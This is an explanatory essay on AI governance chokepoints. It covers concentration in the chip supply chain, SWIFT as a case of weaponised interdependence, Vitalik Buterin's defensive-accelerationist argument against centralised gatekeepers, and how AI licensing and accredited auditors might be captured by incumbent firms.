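# The Case Against Chokepoints and Trusted Intermediaries in AI Governance

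## What are chokepoints and trusted intermediaries, and where do they sit in AI?

A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain or network through which nearly everyone must pass, so whoever controls it can monitor or exclude the others. The term originally meant a strait or mountain pass, but writers on trade and finance also use it for companies, machines and computer systems in a similar position. A trusted intermediary is a party that others must rely on to act honestly between them, such as a bank that clears a payment, a licensing office or an auditor. Both ideas matter in AI governance, the laws, standards and private rules that steer how people build and use AI, because many proposals for making AI safe would put controls at a few points that every developer has to go through.

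The two ideas overlap but are not the same. The only factory that can make a part is a chokepoint, even if its customers never have to trust what it tells them. An auditor is a trusted intermediary because readers of the audit depend on the auditor's honesty, but no single auditor is a chokepoint when forty compete.

Engineers call a part a single point of failure if its failure, error or seizure stops the whole system. A fire there can do as much harm as a theft. They use "trust minimisation" to mean designing a system so that it works even if particular participants are dishonest. For example, the recipient of a digitally signed message can check by calculation who signed it and whether anyone altered it, even if unreliable machines carried it.

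### From the chip to the user

Compute means processing power, which in practice comes from the specialised data-centre chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model for users is called inference. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a model Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 6.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on a cluster of 200,000 chips.

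OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, illustrates how a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, reaches its users. The process begins with chip design. OpenAI mostly uses graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the notes to a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. According to Egan, Nvidia held about 90% of the market for data-centre AI GPUs in mid-2025. Its share of all AI compute is smaller, partly because Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of all the compute that chipmakers have sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share consists of TPUs. Google's TPUs therefore make up close to a fifth of the total, and chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei add to the share that Nvidia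 did not design.

Even so, Nvidia matters enough for a head of government to take an interest in who runs it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and the chairman said the company would not rehire him. Within two weeks the board took him back at President Trump's urging, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors*. Shareholders were also pressing for his return, and one market strategist told the paper that nobody will be able to say how much each side's pressure mattered.

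Nvidia designs its chips but has other companies make them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, or contract chipmaker. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share had already grown from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*. Counterpoint Research, which publishes a separate series, puts it at 75% in the third quarter of 2026. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including those in televisions and laptops. For the most advanced chips, which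 AI needs, Egan puts TSMC's share at about 90%.

TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns onto silicon, and the most advanced chips require them.

A processor also needs fast memory beside it. TSMC also sells packaging, the step that joins the two on one base, under the name chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. New packaging capacity helped to lift its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Lahiri (2026), in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*. Three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, took 87% of worldwide revenue that quarter from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, according to TrendForce figures reported in Chinese by 聯合新聞網 in *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). That figure covers all DRAM, and the high-bandwidth memory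 in AI chips is only part of it.

Finished chips go mostly to very large buyers. Nvidia's top four or five customers have supplied about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, though its dataset does not capture every owner.

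OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, and Epoch AI describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as depending almost entirely on the same five companies. But Epoch AI also judges that most AI compute probably goes to someone other than the frontier developers, so monitoring the data centres would also cover a great many customers who aren't building frontier models.

Users usually reach a model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its output while the weights stay on the server. A model host is a company that runs or distributes models made by others, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. A firm that builds a product on an OpenAI model therefore depends on OpenAI or Microsoft for access, on a cloud company for servers, and indirectly on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

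Some developers publish open weights, model parameters that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. This removes most of the chokepoints between a model and its users. A site that hosts the files, such as Hugging Face, can take them down but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Users still need a computer powerful enough to run the model.

### Weaponised interdependence

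In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that networks carrying money, information or goods tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service becomes more useful as more people join it, and a central operator saves everyone from having to deal separately with everyone else. Over time, a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic, and it becomes impractical for any one user to leave unless the others do too. Companies build these hubs for profit or convenience, but a state with authority over a hub can use it against other states, which Farrell and Newman call weaponised interdependence. Their argument challenges an older liberal view that globalisation spreads power out because countries that trade come to need one another.

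They distinguish two ways a state can use its authority over a hub. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building where a central observer could see what everyone else was doing, the state reads the information that flows through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, the state limits or penalises others' use of the hub, and exclusion hurts them because the hub is so difficult to bypass.

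Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks around the world use to instruct one another to move money. SWIFT refused requests for its records during the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could compel SWIFT by subpoena, which was easier because SWIFT kept a mirror copy of its data in Virginia. American investigators then secretly searched the records for terrorist finance for years, an example of the panopticon effect. The chokepoint effect followed in 2012, when the European Union, under pressure from Washington, forbade financial messaging services to deal with listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's chief demands in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

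To use a hub this way, they argue, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and domestic laws and agencies that permit the use in question. The United States could collect data from the internet companies on its soil, they write, but had no institutions to order other countries off the network. Where two jurisdictions share a hub, both have to agree. The 2012 action against Iran fits that rule well, but the events of 2018 fit it less well. The United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. The European Union resisted, but SWIFT still dropped key Iranian institutions, saying it did so for the stability of the financial system. Germany's foreign minister then began to talk of separate European payment channels.

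Farrell and Newman mention only in passing that the same thing seems to happen in supply chains. Egan makes the comparison with AI explicitly, citing the disconnection of Iran as a model of what the United States stands to gain from a central place in the world's AI systems. The United States is also gaining jurisdiction over more of the hardware, since TSMC already makes Nvidia chips in Arizona and has committed $265 billion to American factories.

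The comparison needs one adjustment. A bank uses SWIFT for every payment, whereas a chip changes hands once, and after that its maker has no regular view of it. What a gatekeeper can see and refuse therefore varies a good deal along the chain:

| Step | Main holders | What the holder can see | What the holder can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Which factories buy and maintain them | Sale and servicing |
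| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | Who orders chips, though not always who ends up with them | Sale |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Whose designs it makes, and how many | Production |
| Data centre | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Who rents, how much, and for how long | Service, at any time |
| Programming interface | OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, or their hosts | Requests and outputs, within the limits of the contract | Service, at any time |
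| Distribution of open weights | Hugging Face and similar sites | Downloads from the site | New downloads only |

Some engineers would like chipmakers or regulators to keep some control over chips after they are sold, as a provider does with a rented service. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that reports on or limits how the chip is used, for instance by confirming which country it is in.

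### Four kinds of gate

Proposals to use positions like these for the sake of safety fall into four broad kinds, which their supporters often combine.

A licensing regime forbids developing or releasing certain AI systems without official permission, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine before a regulator approves it. The law itself creates this chokepoint, and the licensing office controls it. The usual way to decide which systems need a licence is a compute threshold, an amount of processing or training cost above which the rule applies. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4 but almost nothing that a university can afford to train.

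Accredited auditors would be government-approved outside firms or institutes that examine a developer's models and working practices and certify the result. They are an especially clear example of trusted intermediaries, because the public can read the certificate but cannot repeat the tests. They also become a chokepoint if the law forbids releasing a model without a certificate and only a few bodies may issue one.

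Controlling chips is a form of compute governance, which uses control over, or knowledge of, compute to influence who builds which AI systems. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to its adversaries since 2022. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, describes a camp that would go further with a "strategy of control", requiring export licences for advanced chips, large clusters of them and the weights of frontier models. An export licence is permission to send something abroad, which is different from a licence to develop a model at home. According to Egan, the basic reason to start with hardware is that chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, while algorithms and know-how spread easily.

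The most drastic proposal is a single controlled project, in which only one national or international body would be allowed to build the most powerful systems. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this comparison in a widely read memo of June 2024, where he argued against putting the data centres for such an effort in the Gulf states. Winter-Levy warns that a host government with physical access could steal model weights or, if it thought a breakthrough was near, seize the buildings.

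Safety advocates want such gates because they fear that a sufficiently capable system could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its operators' control, and that one careless developer would be enough to let either happen. A few developers are easier to check than hundreds, and developers with fewer competitors have less reason to rush. The race between the United States and China already tempts both sides to cut corners, and Winter-Levy reports the argument that a race among three or four powers would leave each of them even less room for testing.

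The opposing case comes largely from supporters of defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that protect people without giving central authorities more power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is its main author. Supporters expect regulated firms to bend rules or regulators towards their own interests (regulatory capture), governments to abuse chokepoints, and attackers to breach them. They also suspect that a central authority strong enough to police everyone else's AI would itself be a great danger. They would rather work on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to protect, and make protection easy enough that people do not need gatekeepers.

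## What is the defensive-accelerationist case against them?

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" calling for more enthusiasm about technology and for free markets as the way to build it. A month later, in *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology has done enormous good, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed and that the pursuit of profit alone will not find the right direction. He called his position d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, the last from an older idea that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In a sequel, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) answered his critics and set out which regulations he would accept.

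Buterin shares the fear behind most safety proposals. He thinks AI is a new kind of mind that could overtake human beings, and that a superintelligent system that turned against people might leave no survivors. But he rejects the usual remedy, which he describes as a minimal world government for AI. One version is the proposed "multinational AGI consortium", a single international project. He argues that if the consortium succeeded, it would have a natural path to governing the world.

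### The argument in steps

Buterin does not number his premises, but the two essays together support this reconstruction:

1. Advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, so leaving things alone is not good enough.
2. Many plans to prevent this give a small group extreme and opaque power and rely on the group to use it wisely.
3. AI removes the practical limits that used to restrain central rulers, so a bad ruler could now stay in power indefinitely.
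4. Central authorities are often the source of the danger themselves.
5. Governments will exempt their armed forces, and companies close to them, from safety rules, although armed forces are the likeliest to cause a catastrophe.
6. People can build technologies that protect their users whether or not the good side is in charge.

Therefore, people who want AI to be safe should focus mainly on defensive technologies and not treat centralisation as the default remedy.

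The newest example of opaque power is OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to hold the company back if the pursuit of profit endangered the world. In November 2023 it tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. As Buterin tells it, five people acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves until employees threatened to resign en masse, and the staff ended up siding with a billionaire against the body meant to check him. The episode supports only half of the premise, because the board was certainly opaque but had too little power to make the dismissal last.

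Buterin's claim about central rule starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot used to have limited reach and attention, so he had to delegate to local agents who diluted his orders. Modern transport extended that reach in the twentieth century, which Buterin partly blames for the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI could remove the limit on attention, because it can monitor everyone and interpret the data. He notes that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar methods would let a ruling group of 500, or even five, control a whole country.

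Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Buterin credits such refusals with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall. Robot soldiers would not refuse, and he thinks a regime that had them and total surveillance might never fall. This forecast explains why he worries more about bad gatekeepers than an ordinary critic of regulation does. If taxi firms capture a city's licensing office, passengers overpay until a later government reforms it, but he doubts that anyone could reform a government that had these tools.

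Buterin uses Covid to argue that central authorities can be the source of the danger. Several governments funded gain-of-function research, which alters viruses to learn how they might become more dangerous, and he writes that it may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates provoked a political backlash that he thinks could last for decades.

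Some of these examples are better evidence than others. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from. The WHO's mistake is better established and more relevant, because governments and the public relied on its judgement and so adopted its error. The backlash is a different kind of harm, since a mandate can work medically and still reduce the trust an authority will need in the next emergency.

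Buterin argues that the past half-century of military biology shows that armed forces are willing to do frightening things and tend to make mistakes. He expects any government that passes an AI safety law to exempt its armed forces by default, along with the companies that work closely with them.

The last premise links defence to decentralisation. Buterin observes that free societies have often had terrain that was easy to defend, such as the mountains of Switzerland or the highlands of Southeast Asia known as Zomia. He regards the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite of a utopia. He hopes that technology can offer protection similar to that of mountains. More secure computers would give governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and vaccines that arrive faster would give them less reason to police people who might spread a disease.

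In 2025 Buterin argued for combining defence, decentralisation and acceleration by considering what happens when each is missing. Without defence, decentralised progress leaves attacks easy, and the eventual result is either a catastrophe or someone who offers protection and stays in power permanently. Without decentralisation, safety depends on a central authority that may itself be the danger. Without acceleration, the world loses the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

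### What the polls can show

Buterin also claims that people do not trust any particular body to hold this much power, and he supports this with nine polls he ran in November 2023. He asked respondents to suppose that a technology was too dangerous for everyone to use freely and had to be restricted, then to choose between letting one party monopolise it and delaying it by ten years. He ran the poll on three platforms for each of three possible monopolists (a corporation, a government and a multinational body). Most respondents preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. Later in the essay, Buterin describes the choice as one about AI in particular, between a single group with a ten-year head start and a ten-year delay for everyone.

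He admits that each poll was small, but chance is unlikely to explain why all nine leaned towards delay. If respondents had no real preference and the polls were independent, that would happen only about once in 512 tries. Bias is a bigger problem, because most people who answer a poll by the co-founder of Ethereum already follow him, and many probably distrusted monopolies before he asked. Some may also have voted on more than one platform, so the nine results may not be independent.

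The polls suggest that, among people drawn to Buterin's ideas, distrust of a monopoly does not depend much on who would hold it, even though one might expect cryptocurrency enthusiasts to object to a government and tolerate a company. Finding out what the general public thinks would take a random sample and a longer list of answers, including free release, a shorter delay and a licence open to many firms.

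The polls also don't show that people wanted freedom from restriction, because both answers were restrictions. A ten-year delay for everyone is in one respect stricter than a monopoly, since it binds even the party that would have had the monopoly. Someone would also have to enforce the delay against every company and government, probably by controlling chips or data centres, and the question did not specify who. A person who objects to chokepoints on principle should find the delay, which won, almost as worrying as the monopoly.

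Buterin partly accepts this. He asks whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing if it also required developers to publish the models that remained legal. The result also made him worry that people underestimate the downsides of a decade of delay. But he goes beyond his evidence when he says the public resists licensing because it does not want anyone to monopolise AI. He did not ask about a scheme that licensed ten competing firms, which would not be a monopoly.

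### Four separate charges

Buterin objects that gatekeepers can be captured, abuse their power, break down or exempt the powerful. These objections tend to get mixed together, but they are easier to test separately, since a gatekeeper may have one of these problems without the others.

Buterin says less about regulatory capture than about the other three, though he warns that licensing would confine AI development to fewer people, and that states and businesses may collude to shut users out quietly. The charge would be stronger if rules made it harder to enter the market without making anything safer, especially if the largest firms had proposed them. A large firm's support for a rule is not enough to show capture, because firms sometimes support good rules. The charge would be weaker if the licensing office refused or delayed established firms about as often as newcomers, and if it kept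 granting licences to new holders.

Abuse means using a gate for something other than its agreed purpose. Buterin uses the term "weaponized interdependence", an idea Farrell and Newman developed from cases such as SWIFT, and suspects that someone is already using it against the blockchain industry. The use of SWIFT for intelligence and sanctions fits the charge of abuse well. To refute that charge, a gatekeeper would need a long record of keeping to its purpose and logs that outsiders could inspect. A lack of complaints proves little, because American investigators searched SWIFT's records in secret for years.

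Breakdown can happen without a bad motive, when a gatekeeper makes an honest mistake, suffers a theft or applies an outdated rule. The WHO's error about airborne spread and OpenAI's failed dismissal are both examples. Buterin also includes rules that have weakened with age, citing SB 1047, a California bill that set its threshold at $100 million of training cost shortly before the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. A failure at one gatekeeper that spread to everyone who relied on it would confirm the charge, while a record of mistakes that a second auditor or a backup system caught in time would count against it.

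The charge about exemptions is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the law. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes. But exemptions are not inevitable, since the Chemical Weapons Convention binds its members' armed forces and allows inspectors onto military sites. An exemption also does not always defeat a rule. Buterin himself lists nuclear non-proliferation among the slowdowns that have succeeded so far, even though the treaty lets five states keep their weapons.

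The objections also call for different fixes, and addressing one can strengthen another. For example, requiring two bodies to approve a model makes it harder for a company to capture the process, but either body could then block the model by mistake.

### What blockchains taught Buterin

Buterin presents d/acc as an extension of the values of cryptocurrency, such as decentralisation and resistance to censorship, to other technologies. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly. Each computer checks new entries against agreed rules, so a few dishonest participants cannot rewrite the record and nobody has to trust a central bookkeeper. Engineers aim for this kind of trust minimisation, and Buterin offers some evidence that it works. Anyone who can break into the owners' digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars of cryptocurrency, yet most of it has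 not been stolen in over a decade.

The same mathematics can replace some gatekeepers. A zero-knowledge proof lets a person prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A citizen could use one, together with the digital signature in her passport, to prove her citizenship without disclosing who she is. A website could then keep out people with many fake accounts without collecting anyone's documents or shutting out whole countries it considers untrustworthy.

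Buterin also learned from Ethereum that decentralisation takes effort to maintain. The network's participants can choose between several independently written programs, because a fault in a program that most of them used could become a fault in the whole network. One program, Prysm, once had a share of more than 70%, which later fell below 45%. Buterin attributes the fall to deliberate effort by the community, not the market. He therefore doubts that a balance between many competing superintelligent AIs would last.

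Gitcoin Grants, a funding programme for Ethereum projects, let the public signal which projects deserved money. At Buterin's suggestion, it also tried letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many of them hated it. He concluded that decentralised groups are bad at dealing with harmful behaviour, and that this is why even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. This is a large concession, because licensing offices and auditors exist to deal with harmful behaviour.

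The difficulty is also technical. A computer can check whether a digital signature is valid, but no calculation can settle whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Buterin makes a similar distinction between cyber defence, where people easily agree who the attacker is, and defence against misinformation, where they do not. So trust minimisation works well for checking who authorised a training run and how large it was, but much less well for judging what the finished model might do.

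Buterin has held this position as AI has advanced. In a February 2026 post, reported in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he proposed that people run models on their own machines and use cryptographic proofs to verify the models' behavior. He also suggested that AI agents could pay one another, post deposits and settle disputes over Ethereum without a central intermediary.

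### Effective accelerationism and plain opposition to regulation

The name d/acc plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that Extropic founder Guillaume Verdon promoted under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Verdon and Buterin debated on a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, which reposted the episode in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* The agenda included whether AI progress can be steered at all. According to the notes to the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, e/acc means pushing progress forward as quickly as possible, while d/acc means accelerating more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and a loss of control.

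The two positions differ on that question. Buterin thinks steering technology has worked before. The ozone layer began to recover because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research. He agrees with e/acc that regulators can be far too cautious, and complains that the US Food and Drug Administration delays useful medicines. But he objects to the movement's enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks assumes that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side.

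The historical examples do not fully apply to AI. Smog and the hole in the ozone layer were visible for years before anyone fixed them, and humanity survived the delay. If the first superintelligent system were as dangerous as Buterin fears, people might not get the chance to correct the mistake in a second version.

The two camps object to gatekeepers for different reasons. Supporters of Verdon's e/acc dislike any gatekeeper that slows AI down, however fairly it works, while supporters of Buterin's d/acc care about who controls it. A treaty that slowed every developer equally, and that no government could use against a rival, would answer most of the d/acc objection but none of the e/acc one.

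Buterin also disagrees with people who oppose regulation in general. He calls d/acc a more pragmatic kind of techno-libertarianism that would accept government intervention now to prevent much worse losses of freedom later. He favours making people legally liable for the damage their AI does, and if stronger measures became necessary, he would support a mechanism that could switch off most industrial AI chips everywhere at once. He objects to American export controls and Aschenbrenner's plan to outrace China because both involve trusting one side and restricting the other. He argues that if limits are needed, they should apply to everyone equally.

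### Good companies in the lead

The 2023 and 2025 essays deal mostly with governments and official bodies. In November 2026, Buterin (2026) extended the argument in *Contra Scott on SURA* to companies that want to become gatekeepers themselves, though he claimed only medium confidence in it. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised calls for employees and companies to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). According to the blogger thezvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still thinks a worldwide pause would be best but doubts it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback called Plan C.

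As Buterin summarises Plan C, companies that care about safety race to build as large a lead as possible. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up. He replies with a distinction that Alexander once drew. Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. Buterin considers Plan C symmetric. A lead in AI would be as useful to a company with bad judgement as to one with good judgement, and both could believe they were the good one.

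The plan could also defeat itself. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin argues that several companies that each considered itself the careful one would race one another. Each would have reason to keep secrets and to narrow its idea of who can be trusted. This reply is persuasive when there are several such companies, but it has less force against Alexander's main worry that if the careful companies stop, the careless ones will arrive first. Whoever wins that race will hold the power that Buterin does not want anyone to have.

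### Which chokepoints does the argument reach?

The danger of AI and the loss of old limits on rulers raise the stakes on both sides of the argument. If AI can make a government's power permanent, it can do the same for a private group that gets there first, and a world without gatekeepers might produce such a group. Opponents of gatekeepers also have to compare the failures of central authorities with what scattered developers would have done without gatekeepers, not just list them. Buterin's Covid examples do not include that comparison.

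The objections to opaque power and to exemptions apply more narrowly, to gatekeepers who can decide case by case who may pass and why. They apply most clearly to a single national project, where a few people would decide everything in secret, probably with the armed forces as partners. They also apply to a licensing office that judges each model separately, though courts and published reasons can restrain it. Export controls that favour some countries are open to the objection about trusting one side.

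A control could apply a published rule automatically, treat every user alike, including armies, and let outsiders verify that it is working. It would still be a chokepoint, because everyone would have to pass through it, but little of the argument about opaque power or exemptions would apply. Buterin is willing to consider switching off industrial chips for everyone at once, so he does not object to chokepoints as such. His argument supports a strong presumption against discretionary and selective chokepoints, and a much weaker one against others.

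Removing discretion, however, doesn't stop a powerful company from influencing a rule while it is being written. Fixed rules also become outdated, as the $100 million threshold did, and updating them takes judgement. Buterin criticises central control both because officials may abuse their judgement and because their rules are too closely fitted to the present, and it is hard to fix both problems at once. His solution is to tie the rule to something that changes slowly. The quality of AI has depended heavily on the amount of computing power through several generations of the technology, so he expects a limit on industrial hardware to last longer than one on training cost.

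The argument depends most on its last premise, that people can build protective technology that works regardless of who is in charge. They also have to build it in time. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from members of the AI safety community, who argued that d/acc would be fine with half a century to prepare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that. In that case, they said, governments would also have to slow down the bad technologies, because speeding up the good ones would not be enough. Buterin accepted this enough to discuss which restrictions he would support, and described them as temporary measures to give people time to build better defences. The amount of central control his argument allows therefore depends on how quickly those defences can be ready.

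## Would licences and accredited auditors serve the public or the largest AI companies?

The usual complaint against licensing AI is regulatory capture, the charge Buterin develops least. Critics expect that licences meant to protect the public would end up protecting the companies that already hold them. Sam Altman, the best-known early advocate of licences, ran OpenAI, the best-known AI company, which added to this suspicion.

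### The case for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. The agency could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Altman added that new rules should not stop smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects from innovating. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for a licensing regime, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require official approval of frontier models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then drafted a framework that would require risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting for a licence, and regulators could audit applicants.

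*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave a fuller argument for licences, based on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developers expecting or noticing them. Once the public can use the model, developers struggle to prevent misuse. A model can also spread quickly through theft, publication or imitation, after which nobody can withdraw it. Fines punish a company after it has broken a rule, which is too late if the harm is large and the model has already spread. A licence requires the company to show beforehand that it meets the standards.

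The licence could apply at two stages. A deployment licence would require the developer to submit test results before releasing a model widely. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use it internally for some time first. Anderljung and colleagues point out that governments already regulate some risky research this way. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

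They would limit licences to the highest-risk AI, and only if other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also cite two American polls on a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. Support was 52% in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023. Those results are hard to reconcile with Buterin's claim that the public resists licensing, although his polls were about a monopoly and these were about a regulator.

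Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. According to a note in the paper, being listed as an author does not mean that the person or their employer endorses every claim. The affiliations led many readers to ask who would benefit, but they don't make the argument wrong.

### How a licence can protect the companies that hold it

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Governments, unlike companies, can forbid others to compete, and an industry that gets a government to use this power in its favour faces much less competition. Each established firm gains a lot from a rule that keeps rivals out, while each customer loses only a little and may never notice. So the firms hire lawyers and lobbyists, most customers do nothing, and officials hear from the firms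 far more often. Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, even when its stated purpose is to protect the public.

Two of Stigler's examples come from air travel and banking, which Anderljung and colleagues mention as precedents for licensing AI. He wrote that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the regulator that decided which airlines could fly between American states, had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also cited an estimate that the federal deposit insurer had used its power over new banks to cut their rate of entry by 60%.

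The airline case also shows how to limit the problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse an airline because it thought the public did not need another one, even if its aircraft were safe. Congress ended that power in 1978, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept certifying the safety of aircraft and airlines. An AI office would resemble the FAA if it had to license every developer who passed a published test, and the Board if it could consider whether the country needed another frontier developer.

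A safety licence can still favour large firms, because some of its costs are the same for everybody. Suppose a licence requires a legal team, secure record-keeping and a standard set of tests, which together cost any developer $2 million a year, and further safety work costing 1% of the developer's budget. A developer with an annual budget of $10 million would pay $2.1 million, or 21% of its budget, while one with a budget of $10 billion would pay $102 million, or about 1%.

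Delay widens the gap between small and large developers. If the office takes six months to reach a decision, the small developer spends $5 million waiting to sell its only model, while the large one keeps earning from models already on the market.

Fixed costs matter most to companies trying to match the leaders while spending much less. An economist at an American think tank said that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs", according to Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). An extra $2 million is trivial next to a billion dollars, but it would add a third to the $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the training run that Buterin cites.

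Companies can also capture regulators through expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, lists conditions that make capture more likely, including rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies they regulate, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all of them. If developers have the best tests for dangerous abilities, a regulator will probably adopt those tests, along with the developers' assumptions about which dangers matter. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to move arguments into technical detail, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

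Staff also move between regulators and industry, which critics call the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job at a large developer has a reason not to annoy it, and one who has already left for such a job still has contacts at the regulator. One expert in the interview study predicted that AI companies would compete to hire the people who wrote the first rules, because they would have the best contacts.

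The cases that experts described are suggestive, but they do not all favour the largest firms. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted it. In this case a newcomer used government experience to try to escape a rule, rather than an incumbent using a rule to keep a newcomer out. In the other case, Senator Chuck Schumer's top aide became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The extra seat is some evidence of access, but it doesn't show that Microsoft changed a policy.

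Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulatory office without enough expertise risks capture, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the office has good staff. They suggested waiting periods before former regulators work for companies they regulated, rotating staff between roles, using independent experts and subsidising small organisations' compliance costs. These measures would help, but a legislature has to adopt and pay for them, and the companies can lobby over them.

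### What interviews and lobbying records show

Wei and colleagues define capture more strictly than people usually do. A policy outcome counts only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence is not capture, nor is a good rule that companies lobbied for.

In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked what industry wanted from AI policy and showed each expert a table of ways companies can exert influence.

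Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, which is the reverse of Stigler's concern. Only three interviews touched on companies using policy to affect competition, and one of those experts thought that building barriers was not yet a goal because developers still had to make their products profitable. A few experts saw how it might happen. One suggested that large companies would like to turn their existing practices into law, since this would cost them little and force competitors to match them.

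The channel of influence experts mentioned most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. Experts gave the example of companies warning that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through universities in 10, and control over information in 9.

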